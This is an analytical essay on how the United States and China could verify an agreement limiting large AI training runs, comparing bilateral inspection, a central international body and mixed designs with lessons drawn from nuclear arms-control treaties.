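On 24 November, Shih and eleven other researchers from China and Western countries published a paper on how the United States and China could verify commitments about AI. They examine how to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check. To take a made-up example, the two countries could replace an unverifiable promise to avoid dangerous training with a claim that inspectors could test, such as that no data centre on an agreed list had carried out a run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

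Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they treat as complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by their names, these involve, respectively, checks by people such as auditors, technical evidence of what a computer did, and monitoring of chips and data centres. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and expect that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with governments and companies.

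The 2026 paper commits neither government to anything. Even when scientists serving as official delegates planned a test-ban network in Geneva in 1958, diplomats argued for years about who would staff it.

### The case for checking each other

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so inspections in those two countries would cover most of the work that a treaty would need to limit. Both countries also have satellites and large intelligence services. Neither would have to rely on an international agency to tell it what the other was doing, and each could combine its inspectors' findings with secret information that it would never give an agency.

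Secrecy is a stronger reason to avoid international inspectors for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector might learn how a company trains its best model, which other companies would pay to know. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international inspectorate would struggle to hire such engineers, and some of those it hired would probably leave for the companies they had inspected. Governments would have much the same trouble hiring and keeping their own inspectors, but they could prosecute any who sold secrets.

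Direct inspection can also be faster. Under the INF Treaty, the host had to bring inspectors to a site within nine hours after they chose it. Test-ban inspectors would first need a council vote and could arrive as late as the sixth day. By then, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia could have completed a third of a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations.

The rules would need frequent changes too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Two governments should be able to revise a procedure faster than a hundred or more. But even a few parties can be slow. The START I commission took more than a year after a demonstration to settle the size of a missile cover.

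### The case for a central body

A treaty between two governments would still depend on other countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. The INF Treaty needed side agreements with allied countries, and similar agreements could cover some foreign data centres. But unlike a missile base, which one government controls, a commercial data centre may have an owner in one country and customers in many others.

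Those customers mostly do permitted work, so inspectors would need to visit civilian businesses routinely. The IAEA has experience of this, carrying out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, whereas New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check.

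A central body would matter most to countries that cannot monitor the United States or China themselves. If they asked India or France to restrict its AI companies, that country's government would want evidence that the two powers were also keeping to the limits. Shared records could provide some of that evidence, as they did in the dispute over Lop Nur.

When a journalist asked in September whether China's dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said that China wanted to keep talking to the United States.

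Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a treaty with many members. They leave aside whether such a treaty is politically possible. Their model for the institution is the OPCW, especially in its dealings with industry, and their model for the monitoring is the test-ban network. The design has three layers:

1. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with records that companies supplied voluntarily.
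2. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites, and other visits when the data looked unusual or a member state asked.
3. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, a visit to resolve a suspicion of cheating, without any state having to make an accusation.

The automatic trigger is meant to solve a political problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. This probably explains only part of the reluctance, because no state requested any challenge inspections in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

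False alarms could overwhelm such a system. If the network checked 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would trigger 365 unnecessary inspections a year. A higher threshold would reduce that number but make cheating easier to hide. The system would also depend partly on data from the suspected country, which could still refuse to admit inspectors. The INF Treaty and START I avoided accusations more simply, by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without stating a reason.

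### Mixed designs

The nuclear powers checked each other's missiles themselves but left other countries' reactors to the IAEA. A treaty on AI could divide the work the same way.

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would put the United States and China at the head of a worldwide coalition, as the first two members of an Executive Council that could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the verification, but the draft protects each power's right to verify compliance independently, because neither is likely to trust that body completely.

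The coalition would have to approve and monitor any training run above 10²² operations and would ban runs above 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Small groups could therefore escape some monitoring but would have trouble training a forbidden model on one cluster.

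Countries that joined could gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, and the coalition might disrupt a dangerous project. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but countries may be less willing to accept it. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still build a nuclear power industry with foreign help, whereas this treaty would restrict a technology that its businesses already use. Governments might also resent a council led by the two powers, which does not fit easily with China's stated preference for the UN.

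The two-member council would probably not settle a dispute between its members. If the United States accused China of a secret training run, China could disagree, and each government would have to rely on its own judgement, as under SALT. The technical body would be more useful for checking everyone else and for giving other countries a common set of facts.

The two powers could also share a facility, such as the jointly controlled data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which would not require an international inspectorate. A neutral country might still be a better host than either rival, because if one rival hosted the facility, the local police and electricity company would answer to that side.

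The evidence suggests that the United States and China could check a limited agreement between themselves. An international staff would have trouble gaining access that either country wanted to refuse. But a worldwide limit would probably need a third party, because the two countries could hardly inspect every other country's data centres themselves and expect others to believe the results.

### The conditions applied to AI

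Suppose that the United States and China agreed to ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The eight questions drawn from the nuclear treaties would have these answers:

1. **A limit with few members: holds for a time.** MIRI's draft treaty comes with an estimate that an American pause alone might last six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to reach the same point.
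2. **Detection with each side's own instruments: holds only for large sites.** A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could escape notice, and so could a forbidden run at a declared one.
3. **An object that observers can count and recognise: fails for training runs.** Inspectors can count chips, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A cap on the total number of chips would come much closer to meeting this condition.
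4. **Enough time to respond: mostly fails.** Building a new data centre is slow, but a declared one could finish a forbidden run in weeks, so the other side would need very recent records of its work.
5. **A margin for undetected cheating: disputed.** If AI systems can greatly speed up AI research, a small secret lead might become decisive within months or a few years. If progress continues to depend on large numbers of chips, a country hiding 1 per cent of the world's supply would gain much less.
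6. **Similar access without exposing greater secrets: holds for counting commercial chips and is disputed for checking their work.** The side with better methods would have more to lose from close inspection. Military data centres would be the hardest to open.
7. **An effective response to a violation: partly holds.** The other side could resume its own training, much as the United States could have loaded reserve warheads. Cutting off chips would be a weaker threat, since Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could already buy with licences.
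8. **A lasting wish for the limit: no sign of it yet.** Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, but governments can share that concern without wanting the same limit.

Other designs would change some of these answers. Capping the total number of chips would make the limit easier to observe but would also restrict harmless uses. The disagreement over the margin is harder to resolve by changing the design, because it concerns how quickly AI will improve.

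### The case against any verified agreement

Even if inspectors can count chips, a sceptic could doubt that any agreement would last. A secret training run could take weeks and might produce a decisive advantage, whereas a secret missile force took years to build and might not have changed the balance of power much. Checks intrusive enough to catch such a run in time could expose the methods each country most wants to protect.

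Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much speed matters. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the rival needed at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a secret effort. If the effort's chance of success in each period doubles from 10 to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the requirement becomes

10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.2 × 50 − 1

so τ, the chance of detection, must be at least 87.5 per cent. A modest increase in the cheat's speed can therefore demand far more intrusive inspection, which one side may consider too dangerous to accept.

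The technical tools are not ready either. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

That conclusion also suggests the best reply to the sceptic, which is that governments would not have to wait for perfect tools before agreeing on a limit. Inspectors don't need to read a data centre's code to confirm that it is switched off, and a satellite can help by showing whether its cooling equipment is running. Verification research would then make the limit less burdensome, because better tools would allow some data centres to resume permitted work.

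This is convincing for declared sites, but a shutdown would not reveal a hidden cluster, and it would interrupt much ordinary business. Governments would accept these drawbacks only if they feared continued AI development more than some cheating. Kennedy made a similar judgement about nuclear testing in 1963. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that controlling AI requires time more than chips or money, and that the United States and China can help create that time. Neither government has yet offered to slow down.

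In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes a more modest course that he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country could make its own AI safer without first agreeing on how to inspect the other. This would avoid most of the sceptic's objections, but it would not reassure a government that would slow down only if its rival did too.
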